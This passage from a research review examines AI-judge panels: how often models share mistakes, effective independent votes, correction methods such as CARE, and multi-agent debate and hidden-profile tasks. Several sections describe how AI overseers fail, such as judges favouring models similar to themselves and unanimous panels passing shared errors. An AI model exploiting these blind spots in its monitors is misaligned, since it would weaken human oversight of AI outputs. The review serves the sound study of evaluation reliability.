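B × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k + V/k

Asking one judge repeatedly reduces only the random error, while a mixed panel also reduces the persistent error unless the judges' persistent errors are perfectly correlated (r = 1). With three judges and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the persistent error falls by a third. But asking a single judge three times is better than using the panel if that judge's persistent error variance is less than two-thirds that of the panel's members and the random errors are the same.

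Random error seems to be small for many current judges. JEV changed none of its verdicts when Li and colleagues repeated 96 requests. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 items when asked again. When Bassett and colleagues had each hospital juror score three diagnoses 30 times, the accuracy scores varied by about 10% of their average, or roughly 0.3 points on a score of 3. More runs would have averaged out that variation but would not have changed how strict the jurors were.

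Repetition can help more if the question changes slightly each time. Asking JEV about each pair in both orders raised its accuracy from 89.9% to 90.7%, a gain that could be due to chance. For some judges, reversing the order was more useful for flagging possible errors. When Li and colleagues averaged the two orders for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance that a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 82% to 91%. Agreement between repeated runs also helped flag possible errors in Jain and colleagues' fact-checker.

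Mixed panels have also gained little over a well-chosen judge. Rao and Callison-Burch combined JEV with the three cheaper language models by taking the middle verdict, and the panel was not significantly more accurate than the best of the four in any condition. They found the same when they replaced JEV with another fast judge. They picked the best judge in hindsight, which favours the single judge in this comparison, but the panel also meant paying for four judges. Kohli found that nine judges were worth about two independent votes, which suggests why adding more judges would not have helped much.

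Li and colleagues report accuracies and prices that allow a rough comparison between a panel and a single judge at similar cost. JEV, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B together cost between $3.57 and $5.57 per 1,000 judgments, while GPT-5.6 Sol alone costs $6.09. On the difficult questions, the three were right 78.6%, 76.0% and 74.3% of the time. Even if their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right only 85.8% of the time, compared with 93.1% for a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

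All four judges were between 92.1% and 92.9% accurate on ordinary preferences. A majority vote of the three cheaper judges would be right 98.4% of the time if their errors were independent, but no more often than a single judge if their errors were identical. Whether the panel is worth its price on ordinary preferences therefore depends almost entirely on how often its members misjudge the same pairs.

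## Measurements of how often AI judges make the same mistakes

AI models make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. Researchers have measured this overlap on multiple-choice tests, language questions and judging tasks. By the usual right-or-wrong measure, panels of nine to 32 AI judges have mostly been equivalent to only about two independent votes, and the best single judge has often matched or beaten the whole panel. But some of the overlap comes from faulty answer keys, and a panel can beat every one of its members even when their errors are strongly correlated.

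### How often two models give the same wrong answer

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used answers from two public leaderboards. One, run by the AI company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

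On HELM, each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. The models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, random choices would match 12.7% of the time, and the models' wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time. Some matching beyond the random rate is to be expected, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who misread a question might also choose the same one.

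Kim and colleagues then looked at which pairs of models overlapped most. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised the matching rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture (the underlying model design) raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy made a much bigger difference there, with two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matching about 13.5 points more often than two average models. A panel of each company's best model therefore brings together the kind of models whose mistakes are most alike, even though they come from different developers.

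Models from different companies can also be more closely connected than they appear. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no announced link between them.

These shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

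### Judges that favour similar models

A judge from another company may still share many of the tested model's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a measure of similarity called CAPA. Simple agreement would not do, because two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. CAPA corrects for this:

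CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the two models kept their accuracy but erred independently and spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always give the same answer.

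Suppose two models agree on 90% of a set of four-option questions. If each is right half the time, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5²/3, or 33%, and CAPA is 0.85. If each is right 90% of the time, chance agreement is 81% and CAPA is 0.46. Unlike the phi coefficient, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On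 the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

This can happen without favouritism, because a judge without an answer key can only compare an answer with the one it would have given, so it will pass mistakes it would also have made. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones. An answer key should help, as it may have done for the jurors who scored hospital diagnoses.

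Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The researchers could not establish the trend's cause, but question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main one, since harder questions produced only slightly more similarity.

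### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. Each question had 100 human answers, and Kohli treated the most common one as correct. The judges also compared 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is already known to be better.

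| Dataset | Panel's accuracy | Best judge | Panel if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On MNLI, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The panel beat its average member there by about 4.5 points, but beat its best member by only two questions in 1,000, which could easily be chance. On the other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

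All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI questions and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If they had erred independently, almost none of those answers would have been wrong. Unanimity was still a useful signal, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge disagreed. But a developer who had people check only the split verdicts would have had 681 questions to check and would still have missed the 29 unanimous mistakes.

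Some of the shared mistakes came from a common tendency to label sentence pairs as contradictions when people did not. This happened in about half of the 51 MNLI questions that all nine judges got wrong. Adding more judges with the same tendency won't correct these mistakes.

Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three inference datasets, about twice as many as the AI judges. The human panels had ten members instead of nine, but this makes little difference, since nine people would be worth 3.9 to 5.5 effective votes by the Kish formula.

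A larger problem is that the comparison favours people. Kohli drew each person's answer at random from the 100 collected for that question, and used the same 100 answers to determine which one was correct. If most people misread a sentence, their misreading was counted as correct and a judge that read it properly was marked wrong, so the results could not show the human panel's worst shared mistakes. It's still plausible that people add something another model would not, since Shi and colleagues found more overlap between two models than between models and people on safety tasks.

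### Shared mistakes or faulty answer keys

Wrong labels can make independent judges look correlated. Suppose nine judges each have an independent 90% chance of being right on questions with two options, but the answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions. On those questions, most of the judges will be right but will be scored as wrong. The measured correlation between their errors would be about 0.25, and the nine judges would appear equivalent to only three independent ones.

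*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong. In six of the seven cases, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, and Bradley thinks the key was usually right when models agreed on an answer it marked wrong.

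Wrong answers in the answer keys may also partly explain why the overlap in recorded errors rises as models become more accurate. If 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, they could account for up to 5% of the errors recorded for a model that scores 60%, and up to 40% for a model that scores 95%. Strong models may therefore appear to share mistakes partly because they give the same correct answers where the key is wrong.

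The problem is more serious for Kohli's inference questions, many of which are ambiguous. Kohli deliberately drew a third of them from the questions people disagreed on most. On the 51 MNLI questions that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of people had given the same answer as the panel. On 22 of those questions, no answer was chosen by even half the people, so it is questionable to call all of the panel's answers mistakes.

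But ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap. On the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, where the answers don't come from a poll, they were worth 1.99. The best judge agreed with the RewardBench key 2.8 percentage points more often than the panel did. If faulty labels caused most of the panel's apparent errors there, the best judge would have had to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

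### Different companies, prompts and newer models

Choosing judges from different companies reduced the overlap only slightly in Kohli's panel. On MNLI, pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest correlation, 0.16. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven remaining judges were worth 1.93 votes, slightly fewer than the average panel of seven (2.09).

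Knowing which company made each judge is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much the judges' mistakes overlap. The measurement doesn't need a very large test set, since Kohli's estimate stabilised after 200 to 300 labelled questions.

Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or adding some randomness to the judges' answers did not help either, leaving the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered the figure to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. The judges' reasoning seems to have led them to the same wrong conclusions more often.

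A panel of five of Kohli's judges was worth 1.96 votes on average, and adding the other four raised that by only 0.22. For six of the nine judges, the panel was more accurate without that judge, though usually by less than one percentage point.

The 32-judge study by Li and colleagues used newer models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same three inference datasets. When answers were scored only as right or wrong, the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes. Under the Kish formula, this implies average correlations between judges' errors of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's older panel. Pairs from the same developer are too small a share of the new panel to explain most of this increase. We would expect such an increase if models' mistakes became more alike as they improved, but two panels are too few to establish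 a trend.

### Why there is no single effective number

Li and colleagues also show why the same 32 judges can be worth two votes by one measure and six by another. Suppose 60% of people say that one sentence follows from another, 10% say the two contradict each other and 30% say neither. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, a judge that answers "neither" and one that answers "contradiction" make the same error. If the aim is to reproduce the spread of human opinion, the second judge is further off, and the first overstates support for "neither" while the second overstates support for "contradiction".

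Li and colleagues compare the share of judges choosing each answer with the share of people who chose it. If one randomly chosen person stood in for everyone, the expected squared error would be J. Averaging m random people reduces the expected error to J/m, so a panel with error E is as accurate as J/E people. On MNLI, J was about 0.454 and the panel's error was 0.197, so the 32 judges were as accurate as 2.3 people. On SNLI and AlphaNLI, they were as accurate as 3.8 and 3.4 people.

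These figures are already close to their limit. If further judges resembled the existing ones, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.4 people on MNLI, 4.0 on SNLI and 3.7 on AlphaNLI.

The highest figures measure how many different directions the judges' errors take, but not how large the errors are or whether they cancel when averaged. Li and colleagues construct a case with four judges in which the variety of directions rises by 14% while the panel's error rises by 25%.

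The right-or-wrong figure is the most relevant of the three for a panel that votes to accept or reject outputs. The number of people the panel is equivalent to is more useful for estimating how people's opinions would divide. The variety figure does not measure a panel's accuracy, but it can help in choosing members.

### Choosing the members

The most accurate judges don't necessarily make the best panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and tried replacing one or two of them, using the three inference datasets and a set of 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight cases, some replacement improved both accuracy and variety. Among the panels that were more accurate than the original, the most varied had 25% to 56% more variety and was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

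The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. An accurate judge that repeats another accurate judge's mistakes may contribute less to a panel than a less accurate judge that makes different mistakes.

The gains in accuracy are much less certain than the gains in variety. Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same questions, and a gain of 0.1 points is one question in 1,000. For panels of five on MNLI, only 85 of the 3,645 candidates were more accurate than the original, so the winners may partly have been lucky. A developer would need to test the chosen panel on fresh examples.

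Choosing panel members by a diversity score alone can produce a bad panel. Kim (2026), in a study of three-model votes separate from the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues, tested five such scores. One, which Kim calls strict diversity, is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. Two models that are each right 95% of the time and never fail together score 10%. Two that are each right 60% of the time and fail together on 20% of questions score 60%, mainly because they make many more mistakes.

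Across all possible trios on three sets of questions, strict diversity correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the members' average error rate, so it mostly measured how weak the members were. Simple disagreement was also closely correlated with weakness on the two multiple-choice sets, but less so on the third. Two other scores depended less on accuracy, but neither consistently predicted how much voting helped.

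The rate at which two models fail together is more informative, provided the models are about equally accurate. After Kim adjusted for each trio's average accuracy and the accuracy of its best member, trios with more shared failures tended to gain less from voting. The association was clear on two of the three sets and uncertain on the third. Part of it is arithmetic, because the formula for the gain from a three-member vote includes shared failures.

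Kim recommends measuring accuracy first, then looking for models of similar accuracy that make different mistakes. This fits the results of Li and colleagues, who looked for variety only among panels at least as accurate as the one they started with.

### When nobody knows the best judge

A vote beat the best member in only 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of Kim's trios, but Kim had picked that member using all the results, which a developer can't do. For a fairer test, Kim picked the best member using a random half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. The vote won in 16.2%, 12.8% and 3.4% of trios.

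Voting did better in this comparison but still won in only a minority of cases. Each half contained roughly 200 to 290 questions, so a few hundred labelled examples were usually enough to find a model that the vote couldn't beat. These figures cover every possible trio, including many with one strong member and two weak ones, so a trio of well-matched models should do better.

A panel is still a reasonable precaution for a developer who has no labelled examples, or whose task changes so often that an old ranking is unreliable.

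### Judging answers instead of giving them

Models' mistakes also overlap heavily when they act as judges. This matters because many of these measurements come from models answering questions, and checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Nine judges were worth two votes on RewardBench, and a 32-judge panel was worth 1.7 on the toxicity comments that Li and colleagues used. When Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, the models' differences from human ratings were also strongly correlated, although some of that correlation may reflect oddities in the human ratings.

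A panel can have a low effective number of votes and still do at least as well as its best judge. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel at Amazon that checked information about 12,726 products in four languages. The panel had 21 judges, made from seven models that were each run with three different sets of instructions. Each judge read a product description and decided whether it supported, contradicted or left open a stated detail, such as a laptop stand being silver.

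The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. Yet no single judge outperformed the majority vote, which agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time.

The researchers made those labels in a way that favoured the panel. A program had generated each example with an intended label. If the panel's majority agreed with that label, as it did for 11,310 products, the researchers usually accepted it without human review. A judge that correctly disagreed with the majority on one of these unreviewed products would therefore count as wrong. Experts decided the other 1,416 cases and sided with the panel in 786 (56%).

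In a separate check, an expert reviewed 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, which suggests that most of the accepted labels were correct. None of the 12 was among the 100 unanimous verdicts in the sample, but with only 100 cases, the error rate for unanimous verdicts could still be as high as about 3%.

That is still much better than the 9.1% error rate for unanimous verdicts on Kohli's MNLI questions, probably in part because it's usually easier to tell whether a description mentions a silver finish than whether one sentence implies another. The accepted labels also had support from the program that generated the examples, which is a different kind of evidence from another AI vote.

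Scarinci and colleagues also found that three different models with one set of instructions each were 91.8% accurate, while one model with three sets of instructions was 89.9% accurate. The mixed panel was therefore more accurate for the same number of judgments, though not necessarily for the same price. Its advantage might shrink if the answer key were independent of the full panel, because three different models probably resemble that panel more closely than one model does.

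### What statistical corrections recover

If judges share mistakes, a better rule for combining their verdicts might remove some of those mistakes, and Kohli tested several such rules. The Dawid–Skene method uses the pattern of agreement between judges to estimate how often each one confuses one answer with another, without correct labels. Another method weights each judge by its accuracy on labelled examples.

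The best result from these two methods came from Dawid–Skene on AlphaNLI, where it raised the panel's accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about 11% of the gap between the real panel and one with independent errors. On MNLI, the same method lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations between judges, which closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points. On every dataset except MNLI, the best single judge beat all of these methods.

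Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel goes further than the evidence supports. The effective number of votes describes a simple average of errors and doesn't limit what other methods could recover. At least one of the nine judges was right on 94.9% of the MNLI questions, though some of those answers were probably lucky. The methods Kohli tried could not identify which judge was right.

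Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, take a different approach. Their method treats each judge's score as a mixture of the output's true quality and other hidden influences, such as its length or style. It then tries to separate them by looking at how the scores vary together:

1. CARE calculates how closely each pair of judges is related once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
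2. It splits this pattern into direct links between a few judges and hidden factors that influence many of them.
3. It treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights the judges' scores by how closely they follow it.

This version works on numerical scores. A second version, for votes and preferences, uses the direct links to sort the judges into three roughly independent groups. It then measures how the three groups' scores vary together, which gives more information for separating quality from the other influences.

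Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small models as judges. On all six scoring datasets, it came closer to human scores than the other methods they tried. Its largest improvement was a 26.8% reduction in error compared with majority vote, which is a poor way to combine numerical scores. On the same dataset, CARE's error was only about 9% lower than a plain average's.

CARE had the highest accuracy on five of the six datasets that required a classification or a preference. In the best case, choosing between summaries, the second of its two versions was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the first version and 71.8% for the best of the other methods. On another dataset, the first version was right only 54.3% of the time, well below majority vote's 62.6%. A developer would need labelled examples to know which version to use.

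Kohli's results and CARE's are hard to compare. Kohli did not test CARE, and Zhao and colleagues compared it only with other ways of combining scores, not with the best single judge. Zhao and colleagues also used much smaller judges than most of Kohli's. CARE's gains show that some shared errors can be removed, but not that a corrected panel would beat a strong single judge.

The kind of error probably matters too. If judges differ in how much they reward length, their scores contain some evidence of that bias, so a statistical method may be able to reduce it. In CARE's analysis of scores for scientific peer reviews, one hidden factor was associated with review length. But if all the judges believe the same false statement about a drug, their scores may look exactly as they would if the statement were true.

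CARE also assumes that answer quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If a shared preference for long answers is stronger, the method may treat length as quality and give the most weight to the most biased judges. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when that assumption is in doubt.

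## What happens when AI judges discuss before deciding

Discussion can change the judges' scores, whereas statistical corrections can only reweight them. Each judge reads what the others wrote and may revise its verdict. It may learn of a flaw it missed, but the others may also persuade it to drop a correct objection. Discussion has often done no better than a vote when all the judges have read the same material. If each has seen different evidence, a vote can't pool what they know, and AI models are poor at sharing it unless something makes them.

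### AI models and hidden profiles

Human groups usually fail hidden-profile tasks, in which the right answer depends on facts known to only one member each. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested whether AI models do any better. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. They wrote three, adapted five from experiments on people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only the facts given to one member.

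In one task, four copies of a model act as leaders of a village that must evacuate after heavy rain. They can send people over a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or by a driveway or walking trails to North Hill. All four know that West City has hotels stocked with supplies and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the trails. Each leader has one further fact.

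| Leader | What only this leader knows |
|---|---|
| First | The river is just below the level of the bridge |
| Second | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| Third | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| Fourth | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The bridge is ruled out because the river is just below it and about to rise, and the tunnel because a truck near it can't move. That leaves the driveway to North Hill. But each of these facts matters little without the one it pairs with, so a leader who knows only that a truck is near the tunnel has no obvious reason to mention it.

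The instructions asked for messages of a sentence or two and did not mention that the others had different facts. Across 15 models, group members chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single model that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, while GPT-5 Nano did no better after discussion than before. A model's skill at solving the tasks with all the facts did not reliably predict how well its groups did.

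People failed too, though less badly. On three of the tasks, discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. As with the human experiments, these rates don't measure how often real panels fail.

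### Larger groups, longer discussions and assigned dissent

Larger groups of GPT-4.1 mostly did worse. After discussion, accuracy was 51.4% in groups of three, 32.1% in groups of four, 18.0% in groups of five, 28.3% in groups of six and 2.3% in groups of seven. Each size above four was tested on only five tasks.

Some of this decline occurs because each additional member of a generated group holds another fact that the group needs to bring out. If each fact has an independent 80% chance of coming up, a group of three brings out all its facts 51% of the time, and a group of seven only 21%. The groups of seven did far worse than that, so something else probably went wrong too. But the result doesn't mean that adding a judge who has read the same evidence would hurt a panel.

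Longer discussion didn't reliably help either. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a mistaken consensus. But the fall is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures, so it could easily be due to chance.

Assigning members to dissent greatly improved accuracy for some models and greatly reduced it for another. When the researchers told one of the four members in GPT-4.1 groups to take an opposing stance, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. GPT-5 Mini's groups never succeeded without a dissenter and reached 36.1% with two or three. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 88.9% without a dissenter to 30.6% with one. Its groups were already sharing their information, and the dissenter seems to have disrupted them. Assigned dissent has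 had mixed results in human groups too, so a developer should test it on the particular model before relying on it.

### Getting the facts shared

A group can fail because its members don't share their facts or because they can't reason about the facts once shared. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues made every member disclose everything it knew in its first message. They also tested a less strict procedure in which, for two rounds, each member shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. In another test, an extra member summarised the others' disclosures in each round. The table shows accuracy on 18 tasks.

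| How the group exchanged facts | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra member summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Short exchange, then decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every member disclosed everything first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Forced disclosure nearly eliminated the failures, so these models could reason well about the facts once they had them. The short exchange worked almost as well for GPT-4.1, and it raised a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 4.3% to 74.3%. Asking members to share was less effective. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1 reached 36.7% when told that members had different facts and 46.7% when told to share all of them.

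The size of these gains is doubtful because the starting figures are strangely low compared with those for the whole benchmark, where GPT-4.1 groups were right about a third of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups 55.0% of the time. Random sampling of tasks is unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the ordinary discussions in this experiment may have been shorter or scored differently. Forced disclosure was still a large improvement over the higher whole-benchmark figures.

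The short exchange may also be harder to use on real evidence. In the evacuation task, each leader has eight short facts and can share up to four of them in two rounds. A judge that has read a third of an AI agent's log may have hundreds of observations to choose from, and the important one may seem unremarkable, as the truck does.

A program can also direct the discussion while it is under way. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a controller tracks signs such as how much members disagree, how often they repeat themselves and whether they have become confident without hearing anything new. It then asks a member to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact. Requests for new facts go to whoever has spoken least. On tasks like HiddenBench's, this was more accurate than fixed or unstructured discussion, and sometimes more accurate than giving every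 member all the evidence.

Consilience comes with a statistical guarantee that limits how much worse the controller's chosen step can be than the best available one, as measured by the controller's own score for the state of the discussion. That score doesn't include whether the answer is right, so the guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. To check a step, the system has to try out all the alternatives, which takes more computation.

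### A judge and a critic

In most systems where AI judges discuss, every judge reads the same responses, so these systems are not hidden profiles. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested two such designs with four models. In the first, a judge scores two responses and explains its scores. A critic then challenges the scores, with instructions that encourage it to reach a different verdict. The judge can revise or keep its scores, and its verdict after three rounds is final. In the second design, several models judge separately, and another model, called a meta-judge, reads their verdicts and reasons, then either picks one verdict or writes its own.

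The researchers measured how stable the verdicts were when they changed something that shouldn't matter. They swapped the order of the responses, padded one of them, or added a statement that most people preferred one. In a fourth test, they asked the judge to reason through the task before looking at the responses. The consistency rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict stayed the same:

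consistency rate = pairs with the same verdict before and after the change / all pairs

After one round with the critic, consistency fell by an average of 8.3 percentage points, and further rounds did not restore it. It fell by 9.4 points for order, 8.4 for length, 4.4 for the stated majority and 11.1 for reasoning first. Larger models also became less consistent. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself on one of the two datasets, it kept its verdict after a change of order in 71.5% of cases, down from 82.1% when it judged alone.

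Meta-judges scored only 1.4 points lower on average than judges working alone, with no measurable loss when the order changed. Those that read three or four judges' verdicts were about as consistent as a single judge. One likely reason is that the judges reached their verdicts independently, so a meta-judge could compare several separate readings. The meta-judge also faced no critic instructed to disagree. A critic that argues against every verdict will argue against correct ones too, which may lead a judge to abandon a sound verdict in one version of the question and keep it in the other.

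The content of the criticism evidently matters. Ma and colleagues also used a critic modified so that the order of responses could not affect it. After one round with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were 81.7% consistent when the order changed, compared with 66.7% when it debated a copy of itself and 79.3% when it judged alone. This weakens the researchers' suggestion that debate itself amplifies bias. Adding the modified model to a meta-judge's pool made little difference, because the meta-judge picked that model's verdicts less often than chance. The modified model was older, so its explanations may have been less convincing even when its verdicts were less biased.

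Consistency is also different from accuracy. A judge that called every pair a tie would be 100% consistent. If a critic corrected a judge's mistakes in one order of the responses but not the other, accuracy would rise while consistency fell. The measure also can't separate bias from random variation, since a debate that would end differently on an identical rerun can look inconsistent too. When a judge changes its verdict after reasoning through the task, the new verdict may be better. The experiment is good evidence that a critic can make verdicts less stable, but it doesn't establish that they became less accurate.

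### Debate compared with a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured accuracy directly and proposed a theory of why debate improves it so little. Their model of a debating AI works much like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The AI answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it has seen, including its own.

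Suppose five identical judges each start with six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one. Each is right 60% of the time, so on average three of their five answers are right. When a judge adds a ball for each of those answers, it has nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. If all five answers are right, the share rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%. If only one is right, it falls to seven out of 15, or 47%. The average over all possible rounds stays at 60%.

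The judges' beliefs during debate are a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The beliefs change, but debate doesn't make them more accurate on average. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and their first answers are independent, a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. But if they debated until they always agreed, and their average accuracy stayed the same, the panel would be right only 60% of the time. Debate can therefore lower a panel's accuracy without making any of its members less accurate, because it makes their mistakes more alike.

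The theorem requires each judge's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the judges it hears from. This holds if all the judges start out identical and read each other's answers. The theorem also makes the stronger assumption that judges only count answers, so a right answer supported by a good reason persuades them no more than a wrong one. That comes close to assuming the conclusion. Experiments are needed to test whether good reasons persuade AI judges more than bad ones, and the theorem clearly doesn't cover cases where one judge tells the others a fact they didn't know.

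Choi and colleagues tested several forms of debate among five copies of a model, using seven sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy for one model from Alibaba and one from Meta. In the debates shown, each copy read all the others' answers, and the group took a majority vote at the end.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
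| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the whole advantage of voting over two rounds of debate comes from simple arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. On the other six sets, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting did slightly better even without arithmetic. A larger Qwen model did about equally well with either method on the two sets where it was tested.

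Only one of the seven sets resembles judging, since it asks which response people preferred. Debate did slightly better than voting on that set, but every method was right about half the time, as guessing would be. These results are therefore stronger evidence about answering questions than about evaluating outputs.

Debate also takes more compute than separate voting. With N judges and T rounds after their first answers, a debate requires N(T + 1) answers, so five judges debating for two rounds write 15. The same compute would produce about 15 separate votes, or more, because each debater also has to read the others' messages. Extra votes from identical models may add little, but a fair comparison should still give debate and the alternative the same compute.

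### Giving debate a bias towards correction

If debate alone doesn't improve accuracy on average, a designer can try to bias it toward correct answers. Choi and colleagues first did this by having the system keep the right answer once a member gave it. With this change, five rounds of debate brought Qwen's average accuracy to 82.9%. Nobody can do this in practice, because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows how much accuracy was lost when members abandoned correct answers during debate.

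The two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the correct answer. In one, a member kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, each member had a 30% chance of switching to the majority's answer. After two rounds, both had an accuracy of about 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but slightly below a vote without debate. They seem to work mainly by moving the debate's results back towards those of the vote.

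A more promising source of bias would be evidence that judges can check. If one judge objects that a program fails on an empty file, the others can test this. A correct objection then has an advantage over a mistaken one, however persuasively the mistaken one is argued. The urn model leaves out this advantage.

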